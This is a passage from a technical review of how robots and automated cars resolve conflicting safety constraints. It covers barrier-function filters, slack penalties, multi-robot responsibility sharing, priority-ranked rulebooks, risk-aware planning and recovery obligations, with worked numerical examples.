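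if Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0, then Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0

When the weighted d terms cancel, the combined constraint no longer contains the command, so if it is false, no command can satisfy it. In the corridor, the conditions are −1 − u ≥ 0 and −0.5 + u ≥ 0. Adding them gives −1.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so no u satisfies both.

Their main result is that upper and lower limits on the same quantities never conflict, provided the controller can influence each quantity independently. For a quantity y that must stay between y_min and y_max, the two conditions always leave a window of width

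α₁(y_max − y_min) > 0

where α₁ is a positive gain. The result doesn't cover actuator limits, which matter a great deal for a heavy machine. Consider a robot midway between two walls 4 m apart, moving towards one of them at 3 m/s. Under the doubled barrier condition with κ = 2, α₁ is κ² = 4 and the window is 16 m/s² wide. It runs from 4 to 20 m/s² of braking, so a robot whose brakes deliver 1 m/s² cannot reach it. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated their method on a simulated quadrotor.

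Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, include the actuator limits. Engineers can design a barrier function for each constraint separately, and the method then ensures that the combined safe set S is control invariant. In symbols, for every state x in S there is a command u within the actuator limits such that

ḣᵢ(x, u) ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ(x)) for every constraint i

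The filter therefore always has a solution in S. They tested this in simulation too, on a system that controls orientation.

For a team of robots, Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, reduce the question to one number, the *feasibility reserve*:

M(x) = min over λ of [ Σₖ λₖbₖ + Σᵢ max over uᵢ of νᵢ(λ)·uᵢ ]

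The weights λ are non-negative and sum to 1. The term bₖ is the part of constraint k that doesn't depend on the commands, and νᵢ(λ) is the weighted direction in which the constraints push robot i. The first sum is what the constraints require, and the second is what the actuators can supply. Some set of commands satisfies all constraints if and only if M is non-negative.

The reserve also shows whether better hardware would help. In the corridor, equal weights cancel the command, so M stays at −0.75 however strong the motor is. The robot in the earlier wall example that needed to brake at 1.6 m/s² but could manage only 1 m/s² has an M of −0.6, which better brakes would raise to zero.

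In simulations with 6 to 16 robots, Sah and Keshavan examined 52 moments when the filter had no solution. The weights that minimise M identify the pairs of robots responsible. Relaxing the identified pair's constraint restored a solution in 94% of cases, while simpler choices, such as relaxing the closest pair's constraint, worked in 4% to 6%. However, M describes a single instant, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that a solution will exist a second later.

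Warehouse simulations by Wu and colleagues suggest how much these conflicts matter. The robots worked among people who ignored them, and 20% to 70% of episodes, depending on the scenario, included a breach of a required distance. All 466 breaches that the researchers traced began within a second of a time when a robot could satisfy each of its constraints separately but not all of them together. The worst intrusion in an episode was typically 10% to 17% of the required distance.

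### Slack, the usual repair

When a filter has no solution, engineers usually soften its constraints, with a slack δᵢ and a penalty pᵢ for each constraint i:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + Σ pᵢδᵢ²
subject to ḣᵢ(x, u) ≥ −αhᵢ(x) − δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0, with u within the actuator limits

In the corridor, the constraints become u ≤ −1 + δ₁ for the person and u ≥ 0.5 − δ₂ for the cart. If the planner requests zero acceleration, the penalties lead to these results:

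| Penalty for the person, p₁ | Penalty for the cart, p₂ | Acceleration | Slack for the person, δ₁ | Slack for the cart, δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.25 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.98 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² | 1.48 m/s² |
| 10 | 1,000 | +0.48 m/s² | 1.48 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |

With equal penalties, the robot brakes gently and violates both constraints by the same amount. With a ratio of 100 to 1, it almost satisfies the more important constraint. Squared penalties can't make it do so exactly, because reducing an already small violation barely lowers the penalty. Penalties proportional to the slack can, if the difference between them is large enough. With either kind of penalty, less important constraints add up, so a hundred constraints with a penalty of 10, all pushing the same way, count as much as one with a penalty of 1,000. A strict ranking avoids weighing constraints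 against each other in this way.

Raising the penalty does not always remove the slack. Rostomyan and colleagues prove this for robots at a crossing, where a single slack δ relaxes the barrier condition for the whole group. Some slack remains even when every robot brakes as hard as it can, and no penalty can change that. If δ_r is the largest such remainder, the largest slack that the controller uses, δ_m, satisfies

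δ_r ≤ δ_m ≤ √(δ_r² + 2B/p)

where B does not depend on the penalty p. The robot at the wall, which needs 1.6 m/s² of braking but has only 1, shows the effect. If its planner requests no braking, 2B equals 1.

| Penalty p | Braking | Slack used | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| 100 | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| 10,000 | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 0.60 m/s² |

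A higher penalty makes the robot use its full braking, but after that it has no effect. Rostomyan and colleagues therefore compensate with distance. If the robots must keep a margin d around the crossing, the controller works with a larger margin d₀ such that

d₀² ≥ d² + δ_m/γ

where γ plays the part of α in the barrier condition. Slack then uses up only the extra distance and the original margin still holds. This restores the guarantee that slack normally removes, but engineers have to calculate the largest slack in advance, and the robots need more room. The evidence beyond the proof is a simulation of two robots.

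### Sharing responsibility between robots

Two robots on a collision course can both give way, or one can do all of it. If each robot runs its own filter, the engineer has to divide the duty beforehand, and the simplest division is half each. Wu and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Drone A hovers 0.8 m in front of drone B, which is flying towards it at 1 m/s, and a person stands about 1.1 m beyond A. With acceleration towards the person counted as positive, the drones avoid each other if

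u_A − u_B ≥ 1 m/s²

Under equal shares, A must accelerate towards the person at 0.5 m/s² or more. But to keep its distance from the person, it must accelerate away from them at 0.3 m/s² or more, so its filter has no solution. The two drones do have a joint solution, in which B brakes at 1.4 m/s² and A accelerates away from the person at 0.35 m/s². In the original team's warehouse simulation, a joint solution existed in 94.4% of the states visited, but the robots' own filters all had solutions in only 92.4%.

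Sah and Keshavan calculate the shares afresh at every time step. Let θₖᵢ be robot i's share of constraint k and Gₖᵢ the effect of its command on that constraint. A linear program then solves

maximise t
subject to t ≤ θₖᵢbₖ + Gₖᵢuᵢ for every constraint and robot, with θₖᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ θₖᵢ = 1

The value t is the smallest margin that any robot has on any of its constraints. If the largest possible t is zero or positive, every robot's own filter has a solution. The program can't resolve the two drones' conflict, because shares cannot be negative. A must accelerate towards B to back away from the person, but it may not do so even with no share of the duty. If the person stood far enough away for A to accelerate towards them at up to 0.2 m/s², equal shares would still fail, but the program would assign the whole duty to B and leave each drone a margin of at least 0.1 m/s².

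Sah and Keshavan compared the methods in 320 deliberately crowded simulated tasks, with 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 m wide. Filters had no solution in about half of all time steps with equal shares, and in about 6% with calculated shares. In the 160 tasks with robots of differing strength, the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 with equal shares to 24 (15%) with calculated shares. A central computer needs data on every robot's state to calculate the shares. The researchers leave hardware tests to future work.

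Another approach extends the backup method to teams, so that a robot moves only if it can still stop safely afterwards. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, start from an ordinary barrier filter with equal shares, whose command u_cand may be unsafe when constraints conflict. They also give every robot a stopping manoeuvre u_b that suits its wheels and steering, and apply a mixture of the two:

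u = u_b + λ(u_cand − u_b), with λ between 0 and 1

The filter lowers λ from 1 until it finds a value that would still let every pair of robots stop without coming too close. Interacting robots use the same λ, so one command per robot satisfies all the pairwise checks. If the robots start in a state from which they can all stop safely, λ = 0 is always available, even when the barrier filter has no solution.

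Kim and colleagues ran simulations with up to 30 robots and a hardware test with five robots of different types, including a car-like one that cannot reverse. In the hardware test, the robots reached their goals and kept the required separation with the filter, but came too close without it. This is the only hardware result among these methods for conflicting constraints, and a single comparison cannot show how often the filter would fail. The filter guarantees that the robots stay separated but not that they reach their goals, so they could all stop permanently without violating the guarantee.

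### Preventing deadlock

Equal shares can contribute to deadlock, because identical robots that arrive together get identical duties and neither has a reason to go first. Rostomyan and colleagues add that simply braking whenever the constraints have no solution, as some earlier controllers do, may also cause deadlock. They give the robots unequal preferences without fixing who goes first. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, their controller adds to its objective a multiple of

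(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ + u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

where u_m is the strongest braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the second term is smallest when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if two conditions hold: every stationary robot's own controller requests forward motion, and at least one robot k has

qₖⱼ > qⱼₖ and qₖⱼ > 0 for every other robot j

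At a standstill, the barrier condition no longer restricts acceleration, because a stationary robot has no stopping distance. The preferences then ensure that at least one robot starts to move.

A small difference in acceleration can decide which robot crosses first. In one simulation, two robots started from rest 30 m from the crossing, with q₁₂ = 2 and q₂₁ = 1. The formula gives initial accelerations of 3 m/s² for robot 1 and about 2.9 m/s² for robot 2, and robot 1 crossed first. Swapping q₁₂ and q₂₁ reversed the order. When robot 1 failed and braked 10 m before the crossing, robot 2 went first despite its lower priority, which a fixed crossing order would have prevented. If robot 1 fails inside the crossing, robot 2 stops at the edge and has to wait until someone removes robot 1.

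## Priority order: deciding which constraint gives way

A robot at a blocked crossing can only wait, but a car behind a broken-down vehicle can either wait or cross the lane marking to drive round it. *Minimum-violation planning* means choosing the trajectory that breaks the rules least when no trajectory obeys them all. This requires a definition of "least", because a lane departure and a delay are different kinds of failure.

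Suppose the car's planner has found three trajectories and scored how badly each one breaks four rules. A score of zero means the trajectory keeps the rule.

| Option | Collision | Failure to return to lane | Lost progress | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pass and return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Passing without returning is worse than passing and returning on two rules and better on none, so no reasonable method would choose it. The remaining options are to wait or to pass and then return.

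### Weighted sums

The most common method multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total. With a weight of 1 for lost progress, waiting totals 10. Passing and returning totals three times the lane weight, which is 6 for a weight of 2 and 12 for a weight of 4. The car therefore passes with the lower weight and waits with the higher one, and its choice changes at 3⅓. A reviewer who sees only the lane weight of 4 cannot tell which the car will do. The choice also depends on the scene, so if waiting totals 15 instead of 10, the car passes even with a lane weight of 4.

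Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the situation, are easy to misinterpret, and often require engineers to convert different quantities to a common scale first. A weighted sum can also exclude a compromise, whatever the weights. For example, the car might have a fourth option of squeezing past slowly with two wheels over the line, which scores 6 for lost progress and 2 for lane departure. With a lane weight of w, its weighted sum is 6 + 2w. That is lower than the sum for waiting only if w is below 2, and lower than the sum for passing only if w is above 6, so no value of w makes it the best option.

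### Strict ranking

A *lexicographic order* compares trajectories the way a dictionary orders words. The planner looks at the most important rule and moves on to the next only to separate trajectories that are still tied. With the rules in the order of the table, the comparison runs as follows:

- Collision: all three options score 0 and stay in.
- Failure to return: passing without returning scores 4 and drops out.
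- Lost progress: waiting scores 10 against 0 and drops out.

Passing and returning wins, whatever its lane departure.

If an engineer swaps the last two rules, waiting wins on lane departure, 0 to 3. Because the broken-down vehicle doesn't move, the planner gets the same result on every run and the car waits forever. The swap matters as much as the change of weight did, but a reviewer can predict its effect by reading the list. Strict ranking doesn't select the compromise of squeezing past either, since it loses to passing under one order and to waiting under the other.

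### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order forces engineers to rank every pair of rules, including pairs on which they have no view. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, drop that requirement. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives these definitions:

- A *rule* is a function r that assigns each trajectory x a violation r(x) ≥ 0, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance.
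- A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a *preorder*, a relation "no more important than" that holds between each rule and itself and is transitive: if it holds from A to B and from B to C, it holds from A to C.
- Trajectory x is *at least as good as* y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ of strictly higher priority has r′(x) < r′(y).

Under the last definition, only a gain on a more important rule can offset a loss. Passing is worse than waiting on lane departure but better on progress, which ranks higher, so passing is at least as good as waiting. Waiting is worse on progress and no better on any higher-ranked rule, so it is not at least as good as passing. Passing is therefore strictly better.

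Each rule can have its own measure of violation, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a collision. Two rules can stand in three relationships, for which Wongpiromsarn gives these examples:

| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule outranks the other | Avoiding collisions over using turn signals correctly |
| Equal rank | Staying in the drivable area and respecting the lane direction |
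| Not comparable | Safety of property and safety of animals |

When two rules have equal rank or are not comparable, a gain on one never offsets a loss on the other. The two cases differ only in how the rules relate to a third rule. Suppose punctuality ranks below property. If property and animals have equal rank, punctuality must also rank below animals. If property and animals are not comparable, the rulebook need not specify how punctuality ranks against animals.

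### When several best answers remain

If the rulebook does not rank lost progress against lane departure, waiting and passing cannot be compared. Waiting, passing and squeezing past are then all optimal, and the planner still has to choose one.

One remedy is to merge rules of equal rank into a single score. Adding their weighted violations brings back the problems of weighted sums. Halder and colleagues describe an earlier method that instead uses the weighted Tchebycheff formula, which scores each option by its largest weighted violation. With a weight of 1 for progress and 3 for lane departure, waiting scores 10, passing 9 and squeezing past 6, so the compromise of squeezing past does get the lowest score.

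Engineers can also complete the ranking. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) relies on the result that any rulebook has a refinement that ranks all its rules and contradicts none of its preferences. A best answer under the refined ranking is also a best answer under the original. This is mathematically convenient, but it requires engineers to choose priorities that the rulebook did not specify. The car passes if they rank progress above lane departure and waits if they reverse the order, and both behaviors comply with the rulebook.

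### Solving one level at a time

A real planner chooses among countless trajectories, so each step of the comparison becomes an optimisation problem. If cᵢ is the violation of the i-th rule, the *preemptive* scheme works like this:

1. Find the smallest possible c₁ and call it c₁*.
2. Find the smallest c₂ among trajectories with c₁ = c₁*.
3. Find the smallest c₃ among trajectories with c₁ = c₁* and c₂ = c₂*, and continue down the list.

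For robot arms and humanoids, each step can be a quadratic program like the one in a safety filter, and engineers call the sequence a *hierarchical quadratic program*. If Aᵢu = bᵢ expresses the i-th task for the command u, level i solves

minimise ‖Aᵢu − bᵢ‖²
subject to no higher level becoming worse than it already is

Suppose two joints contribute u₁ and u₂ to the speed of a robot's hand. The first priority is to keep their sum at or below 0.3 m/s, the second is u₁ = 0.3 m/s, and the third is u₂ = 0.3 m/s. To meet the first two, the robot must set u₁ to 0.3 m/s and keep u₂ at or below 0. The closest it can then get to the third is u₂ = 0, so the hand moves at 0.3 m/s. If the robot instead minimised the sum of the three squared violations, each joint would contribute 0.2 m/s and the hand would move at 0.4 m/s, a third over its limit.

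Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, credit Kanoun and colleagues (2011) and Escande and colleagues (2014) with running such sequences at kilohertz rates. The problem is harder for cars because their steering and the obstacles around them make it nonconvex, so a solver may settle on a trajectory that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The planner would also have to solve several of these slow problems in every control cycle.

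Halder and colleagues tested the preemptive scheme with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. It took 4.9 s on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In principle a solution always exists, because the best trajectory for one level satisfies the constraints of the next. But their solver draws random trajectories and discards any that miss a higher rule's best value. It often had none left, so the failure rate reflects this solver as much as the scheme.

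### One number for the whole ranking

Their own method turns the ranking into a single number that an ordinary solver can minimise. It first rounds each violation to one of a few levels, a step called *quantisation*. It then gives each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. If rule i has levels 0 to mᵢ, it needs bᵢ = ⌈log₂(mᵢ + 1)⌉ bits, and the total for a trajectory is

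s = Σ c̃ᵢ · 2^(Bᵢ)

where c̃ᵢ is the rounded violation and Bᵢ is the number of bits that all lower rules need together. For the broken-down car, suitable blocks might be:

| Rule | Highest level | Bits | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Failure to return to lane | 7 | 3 | 128 |
| Lost progress | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Lane departure | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Passing and returning scores 3, waiting scores 80, and passing without returning scores 4 × 128 + 5 = 517. A trajectory that breaks the three lower rules as badly as possible scores 1,023, one less than a collision. The score is a weighted sum, but the weights follow from the number of levels, so nobody has to tune them.

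In the tests, the top two rules (the vehicle's own limits and collision avoidance) had two levels each, and the other ten had 32 each. Encoding these levels takes 52 bits, which fit in a 64-bit integer. The method took 0.38 s on average, and where the preemptive scheme also found a solution, the two solutions were almost equally good. However, the planner worked in time steps of 0.2 s, so 0.38 s on a workstation is too slow to replan at every step.

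The scalar preserves the ranking of the rounded violations, but the solver may not find the best trajectory. It draws up to 1,000 random control sequences per round, moves towards the better ones, and narrows the search over 20 rounds. On 10,000 small problems with known answers, its average score was 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version. Against five other solvers on the traffic scenarios, it found an equal or better trajectory in 74% to 93% of cases.

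Halder and colleagues intend their minimum-violation planner to run only when a normal planner cannot find a trajectory that keeps every rule and any attempt to repair a faulty one has also failed. A remote operator or an automatic checker should then approve the planned violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The planner has not yet been used to drive a real car.

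### Tiers of penalties

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company TORC Robotics, gave up strict ranking for speed. Their controller plans 3 s ahead, carries out the first 0.1 s and plans again. It sorts its rules into four tiers and penalises the squared slack in each:

| Tier | Rules | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision, road boundary | 10⁸ |
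| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 10⁵ |
| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 10² |
| Efficiency | Headway | 1 |

All rules in a tier share one slack variable per time step, so the controller sets 120 slack variables instead of several hundred. Limits on acceleration, steering and speed remain hard constraints, but collision avoidance is a soft constraint.

Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a bias towards the higher tiers, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety violation. The trade-off between violations also depends on units. The collision rule compares squared distances and requires 3 m between vehicle centres. Coming 1.7 cm too close gives a slack of 0.1 m² and a penalty of 10⁶ for that time step, the same as exceeding the speed limit by 3.2 m/s, although nobody deliberately chose to weigh these two violations equally.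 Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that slacks in different units are not comparable and suggest dividing each by its own threshold.

In simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic, the controller solved a typical planning problem in 28 ms, but the slowest took 5.74 s. With processor time limited to 90 ms, the slowest took 104 ms, and the solver ran out of time in 11.9% of cases. When that happened, it returned its best attempt, which could be physically impossible. In one case, the planned next position was 15.5 m from where the chosen command would have taken the car. The controller therefore keeps only the command and computes the next position from its vehicle model.

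Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human drive. But it did 2 to 3 percentage points worse than the replay at staying off non-traversable surfaces, staying on the drivable surface and keeping to the speed limit, mostly in the scenarios where it strayed furthest from the human's path.

To test whether the tiers mattered, Hajieghrary and colleagues made all four weights equal. The average shortfall against the human drive grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points with every weight at 10⁴, and to 1.03 points with every weight at 10⁸. Heavy penalties without an order did not help, which is good evidence that the order of the tiers had kept the shortfall small.

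They also count how often the controller relaxed each rule, as evidence that it violates the less important ones, but these counts are less convincing. The controller relaxed the route rule in about 17% of time steps and the speed limit in only 1.6%, though both are in the same tier. It also relaxed both safety rules more often than the speed limit, at 2.5% for collision and 4.9% for the road boundary.

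### Problems in the evaluator

The program that scored these drives has 25 rules, some of which measure little about driving. Two, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no car can violate, so every controller gets 8 of 100 points for them in an unweighted average.

Two other rules measure similarity to the recorded drive. A car breaks the path-tracking rule when it is more than 2.4 m from where the human driver was at that moment, and the route rule when it is more than 4 m away or points in a clearly different direction. The replayed human drive therefore scores 100% on both. If the recorded driver waited behind a broken-down car, a controller that passed it safely would lose points for every second it was ahead.

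The controller scored 10.1 points below the human on these two rules. With all 25 rules counted, it did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. Hajieghrary and colleagues found this problem in their own evaluator and recommend reporting similarity separately.

Compliance also counts time steps in which a rule doesn't apply, so a rule about stop signs scores well on a road with no stop signs. The controller has no counterpart for 12 of the 25 rules, so it can satisfy them only by accident or as a side effect of other rules.

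### When violations are only probable

A planner knows how far it will cross the line, but whether passing leads to a collision depends on traffic it may not see yet. An ordinary rulebook can judge a trajectory only afterwards, when everyone's movements are known. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware version gives each rule a *risk measure* ρ, which condenses the possible violations into one number, and a threshold γ for acceptable risk. The violation of a planned trajectory τ is then

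r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0}

where r_τ is the uncertain violation. Its probabilities may depend on the trajectory itself, since other people react to it. A car that slows down near a crossing, for instance, makes it more likely that a pedestrian steps out.

The choice of risk measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a quick pass has a 98% chance of no collision, a 1% chance of a collision of severity 20, and a 1% chance of a collision of severity 100. A slow pass has a 20% chance of a scrape of severity 10 and an 80% chance of no collision.

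| Risk measure | Quick pass | Slow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severity | 1.2 | 2 |
| Value at risk (the severity not exceeded with 90% probability) | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk (the average over the worst 10% of outcomes) | 12 | 10 |
| Worst case | 100 | 10 |

The quick pass scores better on the first two measures and the slow pass on the last two. Value at risk is a poor choice for collisions because it ignores how bad the rarest outcomes are. With conditional value at risk and a threshold of 11, the quick pass exceeds the threshold by 1, so the slow pass is chosen. With a threshold of 12, both are acceptable and the choice depends on the lower rules.

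Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting ranking is still a preorder, so preferences cannot be circular. The proof requires only that a risk measure never rate larger violations as less risky. Any trajectory that does better than an optimal one under some rule must do worse under another rule that is not lower in priority, so engineers can give a reason for each choice. But both the ranking and the reason depend on the assumed probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare collisions.

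The later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives an algorithm for computing a best policy. The algorithm goes through the rules in order. If any remaining policies meet a rule's threshold, it keeps all of them. If none do, it looks for the smallest amount by which a policy exceeds the threshold. The algorithm needs only a way to evaluate single policies and a known limit L on how fast the risk can change from one policy to the next, not a formula for the risk.

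The algorithm divides the policies into boxes and tests the centre of each. Suppose the policy is the speed at which the car passes, and the risk changes by at most 2 for each m/s. If the risk at 5 m/s is 15, it is at least 13 everywhere in the box from 4 to 6 m/s. With a threshold of 11, every speed in that box has an excess of at least 2. If the algorithm has already found a speed with an excess of 1, it can discard the whole box. Otherwise, it splits the box and tests again.

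The algorithm can stop at any time and return a bound on how far from optimal its answer could be at each level. The bounds are valid only if L is right, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of policy parameters. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge, with rules for collision, braking forced on the car behind, headway and comfort.

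### Tiny gains on important rules

Under a strict ranking, a negligible gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories with violations (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The trajectory with (3.005, 100) ranks first because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, although its violation of the lower rule is fifty times larger.

They show the effect in their own version of the broken-down car example, which ranks collision first, progress second and lane keeping third, with no separate rule about returning to the lane. One path makes slightly more progress than the others but never returns, and it ranks first under exact comparison. After quantisation, its progress falls into the same interval as that of a path that does return, so the lane-keeping rule determines the choice and the car goes back to its lane.

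Treating violations as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance would be a simpler repair, but it can produce circular preferences. For example, trajectories A, B and C might violate the first and second rules by (1.0, 3), (1.4, 2) and (1.8, 1). With a tolerance of 0.5, B beats A and C beats B on the second rule, but A beats C on the first. Fixed intervals avoid this because each violation falls in exactly one interval.

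Fixed intervals also have drawbacks. Two nearly equal violations count as different if they fall on opposite sides of a border. Coarse intervals can also lead the planner to break an important rule more than it has to. In one test with eight conflicting rules and five intervals per rule, it did this with the second-ranked rule, which let it keep the third. Over 10,000 such problems, more intervals reduced the error. Once there were at least five per rule on average, spreading them evenly worked better in the test problem than giving more to the rules at the top or bottom.

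The thresholds in risk-aware rulebooks also address this problem, and they suit safety rules with an agreed level of acceptable risk. They help only when at least one option meets the threshold. If the threshold is 3, neither trajectory above meets it, so the difference of 0.001 again determines the choice.

### Orders that change with the situation

An ambulance on duty may have to drive against the traffic, which would be wrong for a taxi. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated driving, therefore treats the priority order as adaptable. It sorts 19 rules, for which more than 10³⁵ orders are possible, into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and comfort. Anyone who changes the order moves whole groups. Seven groups still have 5,040 strict orders, but people can discuss where each group belongs.

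The paper gives three cases in which the priority order can change. For an emergency vehicle, progress may rank above compliance with road rules. Rules that make the car predictable move up in dense traffic, where hesitation confuses other drivers, and rules about keeping extra distance move up if the brakes are weak.

This only partly answers the objection, because the car must recognise which situation it is in, and it may not detect weak brakes or a slippery road until it brakes. A specification with several priority orders also needs a rule for switching between them, and an error in that rule can give the wrong constraint priority when the order matters most.

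The benchmark scores a drive by adding 2^m for each broken rule, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With the four rules in the original table, passing and then returning scores 1, waiting scores 2, and passing without returning scores 5. The three options rank in the same order as before, but the score doesn't reflect how badly the car broke each rule. Some weighting of this kind is needed because simple counts are not very informative. In ordinary traffic scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a basic rule-based driver broke at least one of the rules in 76.6% of runs.

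### Who chooses the order

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and that manufacturers could add risk measures to it. In the planners and benchmark described here, the researchers chose the priority order themselves.

Chang and colleagues checked their default priority order against human judgment, using a public dataset of 92 traffic scenes in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. The order agreed with the majority in 80.9% of comparisons, nearly as often as the typical annotator, who agreed about 84% of the time. A random forest trained on such preferences reached 82.3%.

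With a separate order for each scene, agreement rose to between 85% and 86%. But Chang and colleagues apparently fitted each order to the same preferences they then scored it on. They kept the safety-critical group on top and rearranged the other four, which gave 24 possible orders per scene, so some of the gain could be chance. The case for separate orders is still persuasive in one example, where several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order ranked a sudden lane change higher because it gained distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

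The definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, instead of its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two points.

Progress and comfort could not be tested with the dataset, so it provides no evidence on whether progress should rank above staying in lane. The researchers' own priority orders differ on this. Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping in their example with the broken-down car, but in their 12-rule traffic tests, lane keeping is sixth and keeping to the timetable is last. The default order in ScenicRules puts progress and comfort at the bottom, below staying on the correct side of the road. Under either of these longer lists, a car that had to cross into the oncoming lane to pass would probably wait forever.

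Ranking progress above lane keeping would let the car pass the blockage, but the car would then also cross the solid line to save a few seconds behind a slow cyclist. The blocked-lane exception to the solid-line rule avoids this by letting the car pass the blockage whichever constraint ranks higher.

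## Recovery obligations: what must happen after a limit is broken

A rule against crossing a solid line gives a car little guidance once it has crossed the line to pass a broken-down vehicle. The car breaks the rule whether it returns after five seconds or after a minute. A planner that measures violations will prefer the shorter one, but the rule doesn't require the car to return by a particular time. Any specification that contains only prohibitions has this gap, which matters because machines with mass will sometimes break their limits.

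A recovery obligation fills the gap with a trigger, a deadline, a target state, and constraints that still hold on the way. For the hospital robot, which must keep 0.5 m from people, these might be:

| Element | Hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The distance d to the nearest person falls below 0.5 m |
| Deadline | Standstill within 1 s, separation restored within 5 s |
| Target state | d ≥ 0.5 m for at least 3 s |
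| Constraints on the way | No contact, and after the standstill no more than 0.1 m/s, never towards a person |

The original clause only required the robot to stop, which left it stuck in the fire door. Under this version, it may creep out of the doorway while people are close if it has a clear path. At 0.1 m/s, it covers a metre in ten seconds and can stop within about 3 mm.

The robot can guarantee that it will stop, but not that it will restore the separation, because a person may follow it. It may therefore fail to meet the recovery obligation too, so the specification needs a further step for that case, such as calling a member of staff.

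### Contrary-to-duty obligations

In philosophy, a *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies because someone has broken another duty. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause trouble in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent and independent, but in standard deontic logic either they contradict each other or one follows from another. This happens because the logic defines a duty by what happens in ideal situations, and in those situations the man goes.

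The robot's case is easier because its breach comes before its recovery, but part of the problem remains. Suppose an engineer joins the invariant and the recovery clause into a single formula:

G (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ G (d < 0.5 ⇒ recovery)

If a single formula requires a robot always to keep a set distance and to recover whenever it gets too close, the recovery requirement doesn't change which runs pass. It applies only after the robot has broken the distance limit, and by then the run has failed the whole formula, however well the robot recovers. Engineers therefore have to check the two requirements as separate rules, so that a robot that has broken the first can still satisfy the second.

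### Recoverability and durability

In temporal logic, the duty to restore the separation within T seconds and keep it for D seconds is

G (d < 0.5 ⇒ F[0,T] G[0,D] (d ≥ 0.5))

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a stricter pattern. For any condition φ, they write

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

This means φ stays false until, within α seconds, it becomes true and stays true for β seconds. Their example is a car that drifts out of its lane because a neighbouring vehicle crowds it. The requirement "always in lane" would forbid any such drift, while "eventually in lane" would be met even if the car returned only for a moment.

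They measure a recovery with two numbers:

- Recoverability is α minus the time until φ next holds.
- Durability is the time for which φ then keeps holding, minus β.

A positive number means that the machine met the requirement with time to spare. Suppose the hospital robot has five seconds to recover (α = 5) and must then keep its distance for three (β = 3). It records these distances:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
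|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first breach lasts from 1 s to 3 s, so recoverability is 5 − 2 = 3, meaning the robot recovered three seconds before the deadline. The separation then lasts only until 5 s, so durability is 2 − 3 = −1, meaning the recovery ended one second too soon. For the second breach, recoverability is 5 − 1 = 4 and durability is 4 − 3 = 1, counting only up to the end of the recording.

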